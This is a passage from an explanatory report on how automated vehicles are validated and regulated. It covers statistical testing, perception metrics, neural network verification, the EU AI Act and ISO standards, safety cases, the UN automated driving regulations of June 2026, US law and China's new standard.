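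**Extreme-value methods**, described earlier, estimate the crash rate by extending the trend in near misses to a gap of zero. Suppose a fleet passes within 1 metre of something 1,000 times per million kilometres, within 75 centimetres 100 times, and within 50 centimetres 10 times. The number falls by a factor of ten with each 25 centimetres. If that trend continues, the fleet will make contact 0.1 times per million kilometres. But if the number falls by a factor of only four in each of the two steps below 50 centimetres, the estimate is 0.6, six times as high. The observed near misses aren't enough to determine which estimate is right. The method also assumes that crashes are extreme versions of near misses. If a car usually judges gaps well but sometimes fails to detect a trailer, its ordinary close passes provide no evidence about the detection failures.

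**Splitting a failure into independent causes** could reduce the amount of testing the most. Suppose the shuttle hits a pedestrian only if its camera and its lidar both miss the person, and each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. Engineers can check each sensor's rate with 30,000 encounters, whereas checking the combined rate directly would take 300 million.

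However, fog can affect both sensors at once. If the lidar also fails in 1% of the cases where the camera does, the combined rate is one in a million, a hundred times worse. To show that the lidar fails in no more than one in 10,000 of the camera's misses, engineers would have to examine 30,000 of those misses. At one miss per 10,000 encounters, this takes 300 million encounters, so there is no longer any saving. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to assuming that separately written versions of a program wouldn't fail together. Engineers can reduce the problem by deliberately testing both sensors in conditions such as fog, but only for shared causes of failure that they have thought of.

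### Whether to believe the simulator

Most of these methods use simulation, and running more simulations doesn't make the simulator more accurate. A million simulated cut-ins without a crash show that the simulated crash rate is probably below three in a million. If the simulated brakes are too strong, the real rate could be much higher.

Small simulation errors matter most when the safety margin is small. In the previous section's cut-in example, the shuttle was closing at 10 metres per second and needed 10.8 metres to avoid a collision. If the real brakes slow it at 5.5 metres per second squared instead of the simulated 6, it needs about 11.6 metres. A run that the simulated shuttle passed with half a metre to spare would end in a crash on the track. Engineers should therefore compare simulated and real runs near the limit, and count a simulated pass only if its margin is larger than the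 error they find.

In an appendix to the EU guidance, Ciuffo and colleagues cover how the manufacturer manages and describes its simulation tools, their verification and validation, and the overall judgement of their credibility. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the results match reality. A simulator can pass verification but fail validation if its equations describe the wrong thing.

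Validation also covers only the conditions in which engineers compared the simulator with real tests. Forty runs on a dry track may show that the simulated brakes are accurate, but they provide no evidence that the simulated lidar is accurate in spray. Developers most need a simulator for the rarest situations, which have the fewest real recordings to check it against. An authority should therefore be more willing to accept simulation for conditions that fall between those of real tests than for conditions outside the tested range.

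### Evidence after a software update

The zero-failure rule assumes a constant failure rate, but a software update can change that rate. Koopman notes that even his 20-year estimate assumed that updates would never introduce a new defect. The strictest response is to restart the count after each update, but a company that updated its software every month could never complete a 500-day test.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. It argues that dividing them would leave too few miles for each version, that recent miles make up most of the total anyway, and that researchers also group different versions when they study technology such as automatic emergency braking. The combined record is a fair way to estimate how the service has performed so far, but it is much weaker evidence about the version now on the road. If the older versions had 3 serious crashes in 250 million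 miles and a new one had 4 in its first 20 million, the new version would be about as dangerous as human drivers, but the combined serious-crash rate would still be 88% lower than theirs.

A fleet as large as Waymo's now drives enough miles to test software versions separately for some outcomes. Given the human rate of serious-injury crashes, a version needs about 14 million miles without one to show that it is better than human drivers, and the fleet drives that far in less than a month. For fatal crashes, it would need about 136 million miles, or eight months of driving, and the software would probably have changed again by then.

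That evidence arrives only after passengers have used the new version. Before release, a company can run the old scenario tests and recorded drives with both versions and study every case in which they behave differently. This works well for a narrow change, such as a new rule for parking. If the company has retrained the network that recognises pedestrians, the car's behaviour could change in any situation, including those that no recording contains, so miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Waymo says it evaluates each new version against acceptance criteria before release.

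A company can also release an update to a small part of its fleet first. If 5% of Waymo's cars ran a new version for a month, they would drive about 850,000 miles. Over that distance, a version as dangerous as human drivers would have about three injury crashes on average, compared with 0.6 at Waymo's present rate. A month is long enough to catch a very bad update, but a version with twice the present injury rate would probably go unnoticed.

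## Measuring the accuracy and robustness of learned components

The effects of retraining a pedestrian-recognition network are hard to predict because nobody wrote the rules it follows. Engineers give it thousands of labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. A reviewer can check the RSS formula line by line against its specification, but a pedestrian detector has no line that defines a person in a wheelchair, and a network that chooses manoeuvres has none that defines when to give way. Although signal temporal logic can express a safe gap in metres, nobody can write a formula for the arrangements of pixels that show a pedestrian.

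### Requirements for data, accuracy and disturbance

Hussain, Caritey and colleagues, in *WP6 Integration of AI Specifications into Design Standards*, a document from the French research project PRISSMA, point out that training data takes the place of a traditional design process. Developers must therefore at least make sure that the training data and the tests cover all relevant operating conditions. (Aviation has a similar idea, called learning assurance.) For the ring-road shuttle, illustrative requirements might be:

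| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Data | The test set has at least 3,000 different pedestrians in each lighting condition, none of whom appear in the training set |
| Accuracy | The detector has found at least 99.9% of pedestrians by the time they are 45 m away |
| Disturbance | The figure stays above 99% with low sun or a dirty lens |

The 45 metres are based on the shuttle's stopping distance. At 20 metres per second, with a quarter-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 38 metres to stop. The remaining distance gives the software a third of a second to confirm a detection. The figure of 3,000 pedestrians follows from the zero-failure rule, since testing a detector on that many without a miss shows with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000.

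Developers testing a pedestrian detector should count the people it misses, because counting images can be misleading. The detector may miss a person in a dark coat against a dark hedge in every image. If it instead missed people in 5% of images at random, it would miss the same person in five consecutive images only about once in 3 million times.

Regulators have mostly left performance requirements for AI components to the manufacturer. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, also from PRISSMA, note that none of the performance requirements in the EU's 2022 regulation mentions a possible AI component. Hussain and colleagues propose requirements that do. One is that the vehicle must still be able to stop safely if a necessary AI component fails. This is easier to test than accuracy, but it helps only if the failure is detected, and a network that misses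 a pedestrian doesn't report a fault.

### Precision, recall and average precision

A detector draws a box around each object it finds, and an evaluator compares the boxes with the true ones. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If a set of images contains 100 pedestrians and a car's detector draws 90 boxes, 80 of them correct, its precision is 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, and its recall is 80%. The 10 false boxes might make the car brake unnecessarily, and the car might hit some of the 20 pedestrians the detector missed.

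The detector also gives each box a confidence score, and engineers choose a cut-off below which the car ignores a box. Lowering the cut-off usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all cut-offs, and mean average precision is its mean over object classes, such as cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Both make detectors easy to compare, but neither measures performance at the single cut-off a car uses on the road, and in mean average precision a high score for cars can offset a low one for cyclists.

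The evaluator must also decide when a box is correct. A common measure is intersection over union, the overlap between the detected and true boxes divided by the total space they cover. Seen from above, a pedestrian might fill a square half a metre wide. If the detector places that square 10 centimetres too far to one side, the result is 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or 67%. Under a 70% threshold, the evaluator would record both a missed pedestrian and a false box, although the car would have braked correctly. The same error along the length of a 4.5-metre car gives 96%.

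### How the better average can be the worse detector

Suppose a test set has 200 pedestrians 10 metres away and 800 pedestrians 50 metres away, and two detectors that never draw a false box are tested on it. Each detector's average precision then equals its recall.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Found at 10 m | 180 of 200 | 198 of 200 |
| Found at 50 m | 760 of 800 | 712 of 800 |
| Average precision | 94% | 91% |
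| Missed at 10 m | 20 | 2 |
| Recall weighted by 1 ÷ distance | 92% | 95% |

Detector A has the better average but misses ten times as many nearby pedestrians. Weighting each pedestrian by the inverse of their distance reverses the ranking. This weighting would suit a shuttle crossing a pedestrian square at 5 metres per second, which can stop in less than 4 metres. At 20 metres per second, a pedestrian first detected 10 metres away is already too close for the shuttle to stop in time, so detection at 50 metres matters more. The weighting therefore has to depend on speed as well as distance.

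*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric that weights objects by speed, orientation, distance, size and the damage a collision could cause. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaches a junction and fails to detect another vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. As the two get closer, the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most other objects. The example shows that the safety score responds to a dangerous missed detection, but a chosen scenario can't show that the score predicts crashes in general.

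### Whether detection scores predict driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Schreier, Renz and colleagues used a simulator to test how well detection metrics predict driving performance. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave them 16 detectors. They ran each detector on the same 36 routes, with the rest of the driving software unchanged, and then calculated the linear correlation of each detection metric with the number of collisions and with a driving score that combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and violations.

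| Metric | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average precision weighted by 1 ÷ distance | Below 0.81 | 0.96 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The nuScenes score combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. It compares boxes by the distance between their centres, which avoids the problem with small objects. The last metric measures how far the planned path moves when the planner receives the detector's output instead of the true positions. It was the least closely linked to collisions, even though it sounds the most relevant to driving. Averaging over a whole route may hide the few moments that matter.

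Ordinary average precision correlated with driving results more strongly than its critics might expect. It takes about four minutes to compute, whereas driving the routes with one detector takes three days. But including half-trained detectors probably widened the range of quality, which tends to strengthen a correlation, and all 16 detectors worked with the same planner, so the result may not hold with other planners. The correlations also can't provide a pass mark, because they would be the same if every detector had crashed ten times as often.

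### Robustness to small changes, fog and unfamiliar conditions

"Robustness" has several meanings, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. The strictest concerns small worst-case changes. A network is robust at an image x, within a limit ε, if it gives the same answer for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs by more than ε:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

If brightness has 256 levels, an ε of 1/255 allows each value to move by one level. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Each can go down, stay the same or go up, giving more than 10^1,465 possible images, so testing them all is impossible. The definition matters because an attacker can search for the one change that fools the network.

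Training for this kind of robustness can reduce a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One trained for an ε of 2/255 classified 84% of the photographs correctly, and a verification tool could prove it both correct and robust for 66%. For a network of the same design trained for an ε of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. A pedestrian detector that lost this much ordinary accuracy would be more dangerous on most streets, where it would encounter many pedestrians but few attackers.

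Natural corruption, such as fog, rain or a dirty lens, usually changes the image far more. If fog replaces 30% of the light from a scene with pale grey, a black pixel moves from level 0 to about 60, thirty times the change that 2/255 allows. Engineers therefore measure accuracy at several levels of severity. If the shuttle's detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians in clear air but only 97% when visibility drops to 100 metres, the developers can exclude such fog from the ODD. Régnier and colleagues show 15 types of computer-generated corruption, covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects. These are easy to apply to any image, but developers need to compare the simulated fog with real fog, which also scatters headlights and lidar beams.

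Accuracy can also fall when the image is clear but conditions differ from those in the training data. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to recognise German traffic signs that identified 96% of German signs, 88% of Belgian ones and 82% of Chinese ones. Its error rate was about five times as high on Chinese signs as on German signs, even though the test included only types of sign that also exist in Germany. When shown a type of sign it had never seen, the network could only choose one of its 43 German classes.

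Hussain and colleagues would require a vehicle to detect on its own when it can't drive safely, and then stop. A developer could add a monitor that flags unfamiliar images, but the monitor's errors would also have to be measured. At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images would raise 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring a full second of flagged images before raising an alarm would remove most false alarms, but the shuttle would travel 20 metres in that time.

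### What formal verification proves

A test checks one input at a time, while formal verification proves that a network has a stated property for every input in a defined set. For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and the other computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with zero. The output is their sum, and engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5.

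Each neuron is at most 1, so a quick upper bound on the output is 2, which is too loose to prove the property. A verifier then splits the problem into two cases. The second neuron is zero if x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and the first is zero if x₂ is larger. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs. The best tools combine bounds and splitting. But each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have 2^300 cases, and a tool succeeds only if its bounds eliminate nearly all of them.

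The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers have studied 45 small networks that give its turn advice, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers describing its own aircraft and another one nearby, and scores five possible advisories. One property the networks should satisfy is that they never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and flying towards them. Engineers can specify such a property because the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed.

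Checking four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each makes 186 queries. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, with a limit of about two minutes per query, three tools solved all 186. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. A counterexample shows that a network can violate the property, but not how often an aircraft would meet that situation. Like the RSS proof, a proof about the network assumes correct inputs, and doesn't show that a pilot who followed the advice would avoid a collision.

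Neural network verification is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 main sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 sets, and the best tool solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94%. The runner-up solved 3,108. It was new, and two researchers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

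Neural networks that process camera images remain much harder to verify. The best tool solved 38 of 60 robustness queries about image classifiers, in a set that deliberately included difficult ones. One object detector in the competition takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a camera with 2 million pixels supplies over 700 times as many pixels. Another set of problems covers camera movement, but only movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

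Faster verification tools won't remove the main obstacle, which is writing the specification. Nobody can define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so engineers usually prove that the network is robust to small changes in chosen images. These proofs provide no guarantee about other images, and if the network is wrong about the original image, a proof of robustness shows only that it makes the same mistake on similar ones.

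The tools can also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result from the winner, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from a new tool, which had a bug in how it reported counterexamples that caused most of its errors. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a mistaken claim of proof is harder to catch. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that another program can check, and a certification authority would have good reason to require such proofs.

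### The AI Act and the standards it needs

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no numerical thresholds. Providers must declare the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use. The systems must cope with errors, faults and attacks that tamper with the training data or inputs. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, which remain under type-approval law, although the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI. It does apply to some related systems, such as AI safety components in road traffic management.

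Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, which the Commission then reviews and lists in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission has requested standards on accuracy and robustness, among other subjects.

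The first standard in place, EN 18286, covers quality management. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Work on the accuracy and robustness standards has barely begun. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, dates the start of work on accuracy to 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. DIN had previously listed a single draft on both, begun in May 2025. A separate draft on evaluating computer vision, which would help developers choose, calculate and interpret metrics, is further along. CEN's *Artificial Intelligence* lists its planned publication date as March 2027.

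The EU has meanwhile postponed the duties. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, they now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The schedule is still tight. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that EN 18286 would go out for comment within weeks, and that a standard with a positive response could skip the final vote. EN 18286 still took about another year to reach the Official Journal. At that pace, the accuracy standard would have to go out for comment by about the end of 2026 to be ready in time. Moving faster also has drawbacks. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more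 openness in how the standards bodies work.

### What the ISO standards require

International standards fill part of the gap, mainly by prescribing methods. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) sets out how to measure and report the performance of classifiers, such as a network that identifies traffic signs, so that comparisons are fair. It covers the choice of metrics and test data. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists a successor in preparation that also covers tasks such as predicting a number, which would suit a network that estimates distance.

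ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, available in Europe as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), surveys existing methods. The second part explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods like those used on ACAS Xu, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*. A third part, on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025.

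ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, was written for road vehicles. Developers who follow it are expected to derive safety requirements for an AI component from those of the vehicle, manage data sets as carefully as designs, and argue with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also covers monitoring after release. A developer who followed all three documents would have well-organised evidence, but would still have to justify a figure such as the shuttle's 99.9%.

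### End-to-end driving models

Engineers can calculate all these component metrics only if they can see what the detector found. An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns camera images into a planned path or steering commands. It does not have to produce a list of pedestrians, so engineers may have nothing from which to calculate precision or recall. Developers can train it to mark pedestrians as an extra output, but the planned path may not depend on that output, so the network could mark a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path that hits them.

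One substitute is to score the planned path, traditionally by its distance from the path a human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on recorded scenes, where the car never carries out its plan, with results in a simulator, where it does. Across seven models, the traditional score had no significant correlation with driving performance, and the model with the smallest error drove second worst.

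A newer measure, the PDM score, multiplies scores for avoiding at-fault collisions and staying on the road by a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress. A plan that causes a collision can score zero however comfortable it is, so a high average does not hide a dangerous weakness. Across eight models, the PDM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance, compared with 0.83 for progress along the route and 0.45 for the collision score alone.

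The collision marks ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5, which left little variation to correlate with anything, and the driving score itself rewards completing the route. These results therefore don't show that progress matters more than avoiding collisions. The model with the best collision mark came fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that the protocol behind these results counts slow driving separately, so the cause is unclear.

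Developers can also use metamorphic testing, which checks how a model's output changes when they make a controlled change to its input. If they turn a blue sky grey, the car's path should stay the same, and if they add a pedestrian to the crossing, the car should slow down. The requirement then covers what the network does instead of what it detects. Developers can run these tests without access to the network's internals, but they can't tell from a failure whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected her and responded wrongly.

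Vehicle-level rules, such as the EU's cut-in formula, apply unchanged to an end-to-end model. But without component evidence, an authority has to rely more on whole-vehicle tests, and the previous section showed that rare failures can require many of them. A developer could reduce this testing by adding an independent checker with its own sensors that brakes the vehicle if the planned path violates a rule such as the RSS minimum gap. The checker would need its own detector, whose recall engineers could measure in the usual way.

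## Choosing between a fixed test and a safety case

An authority has to decide whether to approve a vehicle even if it can't examine the parts of the vehicle's end-to-end driving model. It can set a fixed test with a numerical pass mark. Or it can require a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues with evidence that the vehicle is safe, and then judge the argument. Vehicle rules have traditionally used fixed tests. The UN rules of June 2026 rely mainly on the safety case, an approach that US law makes difficult to copy.

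### A fixed test for traffic lights

*Intelligent and connected vehicles* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2022), China's standard for track tests, includes a typical fixed test. A car drives through a junction nine times, three times each going straight on, turning left and turning right, and meets each state of the traffic light at least once in each direction. When it goes straight on or turns left at a red light, it must stop with its whole body behind the line and its front within 2 metres of it. It must then move off within 3 seconds of the light turning green. For buses and lorries, the limits are 4 metres and 5 seconds.

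Two teams with the same equipment should reach the same verdict on the same car. The wording also closes the loophole mentioned earlier, in which a lorry could meet a stopping-distance metric by stopping just past the line.

But nine runs are weak evidence. Only two of them need to test whether the car stops at a red light, and a car that ran one red light in ten would pass both 81% of the time. The test also assumes Chinese traffic law. A car turning right at a red light must go through without stopping, so a car that came to a full stop first, as US law generally requires, would fail.

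### A small safety case, worked through

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and records the evidence and doubts for each. Suppose the developers of the ring-road shuttle want to show that it will hit a stopped vehicle less than once in 100,000 hours. The shuttle comes across a stopped vehicle in its lane about once every 100 hours, or about 1,000 times in 100,000 hours, so it must hit fewer than one in 1,000 of them.

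By the earlier calculation, the shuttle has to detect the vehicle from at least 45 metres away, because it needs about 38 metres to stop and about 7 to confirm the detection. The developers argue that it will stop in time if it has a clear view from that distance, detects the vehicle at 45 metres or more, and brakes as hard as they assume.

| Sub-claim | Metric and pass mark | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
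| It detects stopped vehicles in time | Fewer than 1 in 2,000 undetected at 45 m | 6,000 different vehicles, none missed | No recordings with low sun |
| It brakes hard enough | At least 6 m/s² in every stop | 200 track stops, the weakest at 6.3 m/s² | All on new tyres |
| It has a clear view from 45 m | Gap to the vehicle ahead of at least 57 m | 500 hours of driving, with shorter gaps only after cut-ins | Cut-ins |

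The shuttle passes on all three metrics, so a reviewer would next examine the doubts. An earlier example assumed that the shuttle meets a low trailer with the sun in its camera once in 20,000 hours. If it failed to detect the trailer each time, it would have five collisions in 100,000 hours, and the claim allows only one. The developers can collect recordings with low sun, or keep the shuttle off the road when the sun is low.

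The tyres matter less. If worn tyres reduced the braking to 5.5 metres per second squared, the shuttle would need about 41 metres to stop, which is still under 45 metres but leaves only 0.18 seconds to confirm a detection instead of a third of a second. The developers can repeat the track stops on worn tyres.

The doubt about cut-ins is more serious, because it concerns the specification itself. The specification allows a gap shorter than 57 metres for 10 seconds after another vehicle cuts in. If vehicles cut in six times an hour, this exception covers one minute of each hour, so it will apply to about 17 of the 1,000 stopped vehicles. A car that has just cut in 15 metres ahead hides whatever is in front of it. If its driver swerves round a stopped vehicle at the last moment, the shuttle may first see that vehicle from about 30 metres away, which is too close to stop. If this happened in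 one in ten of those 17 cases, the shuttle would have 1.7 collisions in 100,000 hours, which is over the limit.

The developers could look for recordings in which a driver cut in and then met a stopped vehicle. By the zero-failure rule, 150 cases without a late swerve would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one driver in 50 swerves late. That would lower the figure to 0.33 collisions. The detection evidence allows for another 0.5, so the total would be 0.83 and the claim would narrowly hold again. Confidence would fall to about 90%, because both figures have to be right.

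A regulator who tested the shuttle only with a stationary car in plain view would have passed it without learning about the cut-ins. The safety case exposes the problem, provided someone thinks to ask what a car that has just cut in might be blocking from view.

### ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600

Developers can take some sub-claims from the several standards that list what can go wrong. Under ISO 26262, the standard on faults in a vehicle's electronics, developers rate each malfunction by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it matters, and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. The three ratings determine a class from A to D, and D has the strictest requirements.

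A failure of the shuttle's brake controller on the ring road is in class D because it could kill people, the situation is common, and no driver is there to take over. The same failure would be in class C in a car whose driver could normally still prevent the crash. Removing the driver can therefore make the requirements stricter even if the engineers change nothing else. The standard's target for class D is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. This target covers parts such as chips and wiring. For software mistakes, the standard prescribes development and review methods instead of a failure rate.

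ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns dangers that arise when nothing has broken. For example, the shuttle may drive into the low trailer even though its camera, software and brakes all work as designed. The standard requires developers to look for conditions that trigger such behaviour, such as low sun, and then improve the system or narrow its ODD. They must also search for hazardous situations that nobody has yet identified. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as passengers standing when they should be seated. Developers choose their own acceptance criteria and must justify them.

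UL, a US standards organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020. Koopman, the critic of net-risk tests, led the drafting. The standard covers the whole safety case and was written for vehicles without a human driver. It contains long lists of topics the case must address, including maintenance, interaction with pedestrians and the reliability of the developers' tools. An assessor independent of the developers checks the case against these lists. UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable crash rate or prescribe a particular technology or form of argument.

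| Standard | What it would add to the shuttle's case | Numbers it sets |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What happens if the brake controller fails | Targets for random hardware failures |
| ISO 21448 | What happens if low sun hides a trailer | None for acceptable risk |
| UL 4600 | Whether the case leaves out a known topic | None for acceptable risk |

A developer could follow all three and still miss the problem with cut-ins. The lists make omissions less likely and give an assessor grounds to ask about topics the developer would rather avoid.

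### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, parties to the 1998 agreement on vehicle rules established Global Technical Regulation 26, on automated driving systems, by consensus vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom among those in favour. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. At the same session, the UN forum adopted UN Regulation 185, which has the same technical requirements, for the 1958 agreement.

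According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the text put to the vote has four main requirements for the manufacturer: run a safety management system; validate the vehicle in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads; write a comprehensive safety case; and monitor and report on the vehicle in service. The system must also meet the careful-driver standard discussed earlier.

A safety management system is the set of processes a manufacturer uses to find, reduce and track risk over a product's life. For the shuttle, these processes would determine who is told when a lorry ahead brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, and who then decides, and how quickly, whether the 57-metre gap is still long enough. They would also ensure that the developers find out if a supplier changes the camera's lens. Auditors check that the processes exist and that staff follow them. According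 to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, the January 2026 draft required periodic independent audits, both internal and external, and covered every stage from development to use on the road.

In the safety case, the manufacturer has to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Under the draft, authorities would also judge whether the manufacturer's simulators were credible, and they could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

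The draft's requirements for driving were qualitative. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to reduce its severity. Sidley notes that the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The later amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) mostly concern numbering, wording, data recording and what the system does when it can't continue driving. The drafting group's Japanese co-chair told the UN forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

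Qualitative duties depend heavily on definitions. In May, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the change would require the system to respond to insects. A definition that includes animals has to specify which ones the duty covers. The working party put off the decision.

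### When the rules take effect and who explains them

Regulation 185 should enter into force around the end of January 2027, based on the six-month objection period in the United Nations notice. In June, UN News had expected it to enter into force in about a month. The global technical regulation has been in the UN's registry since the vote, but it binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into its own law.

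Authorities will also have a guidance document that explains how to interpret the requirements and what evidence to expect, so that manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules in the same way. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date, about two months after the regulation should take effect. Some countries wanted to finish it sooner, but others said that changing the schedule could disrupt their national consultations. The first applicants may therefore have to work from a draft.

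The guidance isn't binding, and it leaves open some of the hardest choices, including how to define the careful driver. A proposal on that definition, published by UNECE, recommends care in selecting and interpreting data about human drivers. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial online guide, a revision in November 2026 clarified that a system that has to drive in "real time" may combine sensor data with stored information such as maps.

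The countries leading the work have asked for permission to draft at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, and GlobalAutoRegs lists January 2028 and January 2029 as the deadlines for the drafts. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, also describes the rules as a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

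### The conflict with US law

US law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be objective. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court interpreted this to mean that a test must give the same result whenever the conditions are the same, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings, not opinion. The court found that a crash protection standard failed this requirement because it described the test dummy too loosely. A standard that required an automated vehicle to match a careful driver would fail for the same reason if it described that driver too loosely.

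In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked for comments on the UN draft, including on any conflicts with NHTSA's own standards. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, objected in February that the careful-driver requirement "lacks objective measurement criteria". The draft didn't define the driver or explain how a manufacturer would show that its system was as good as that driver. The Alliance also quoted NHTSA's statement that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards don't yet exist.

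It had similar objections to other requirements. It called the ban on causing collisions unachievable because sensors can be blocked, people are unpredictable and vehicles need distance to stop. It also objected that a duty to obey traffic rules would be hard to write into a federal standard, because states and cities set those rules and many of them require judgement. Manufacturers would also have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many scenarios are enough.

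The Alliance is right that nobody can measure "competent and careful" across all driving. Engineers have measured it for a few scenarios, as in UN Regulation 157, but even there the two simulated drivers often give different results. However, no instrument can measure the Alliance's proposed interim substitute, the absence of unreasonable risk, either. In the longer term, the Alliance wants scenario-based metrics with acceptance criteria, which would fit US law much better.

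The Alliance supports safety cases in principle but argues that they don't belong in a federal safety standard, because such a standard must address vehicle performance and a safety case is a document. It suggests that NHTSA could require one under a separate regulation, as it already does for reports and records. It opposes a review before sale, which would amount to a type approval scheme. NHTSA has no legal authority to run one, and the draft set no deadline for the review and no way to appeal.

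Despite this, the Alliance supported adoption, and the United States voted in favour. Common rules would make it easier for US companies to sell abroad. Support also has little effect on the industry at home, because the vote doesn't change US law. According to NHTSA, each country is expected to start a process for incorporating some or all of the text, and a country that decides it can't do so must tell the UN forum why. Sidley expected that the United States would "almost certainly" not copy the text into its regulations.

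In early 2026, the United States had no federal regulation on how an automated driving system must perform. NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for reviewing and overseeing automated vehicles, in January 2025, and has since begun a multi-year research project on modernising its standards. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over these vehicles and replace the various state rules with a federal framework. Until Congress or NHTSA acts, a company must meet the existing federal standards, which barely address driving, and the rules of each state, such as California's.

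### China's mandatory standard

On 30 July 2026 China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers cars, buses and lorries at Level 3, where a person must take over when asked, and Level 4, where the system needs no human to take over within its ODD. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) notes that the standard excludes automated parking.

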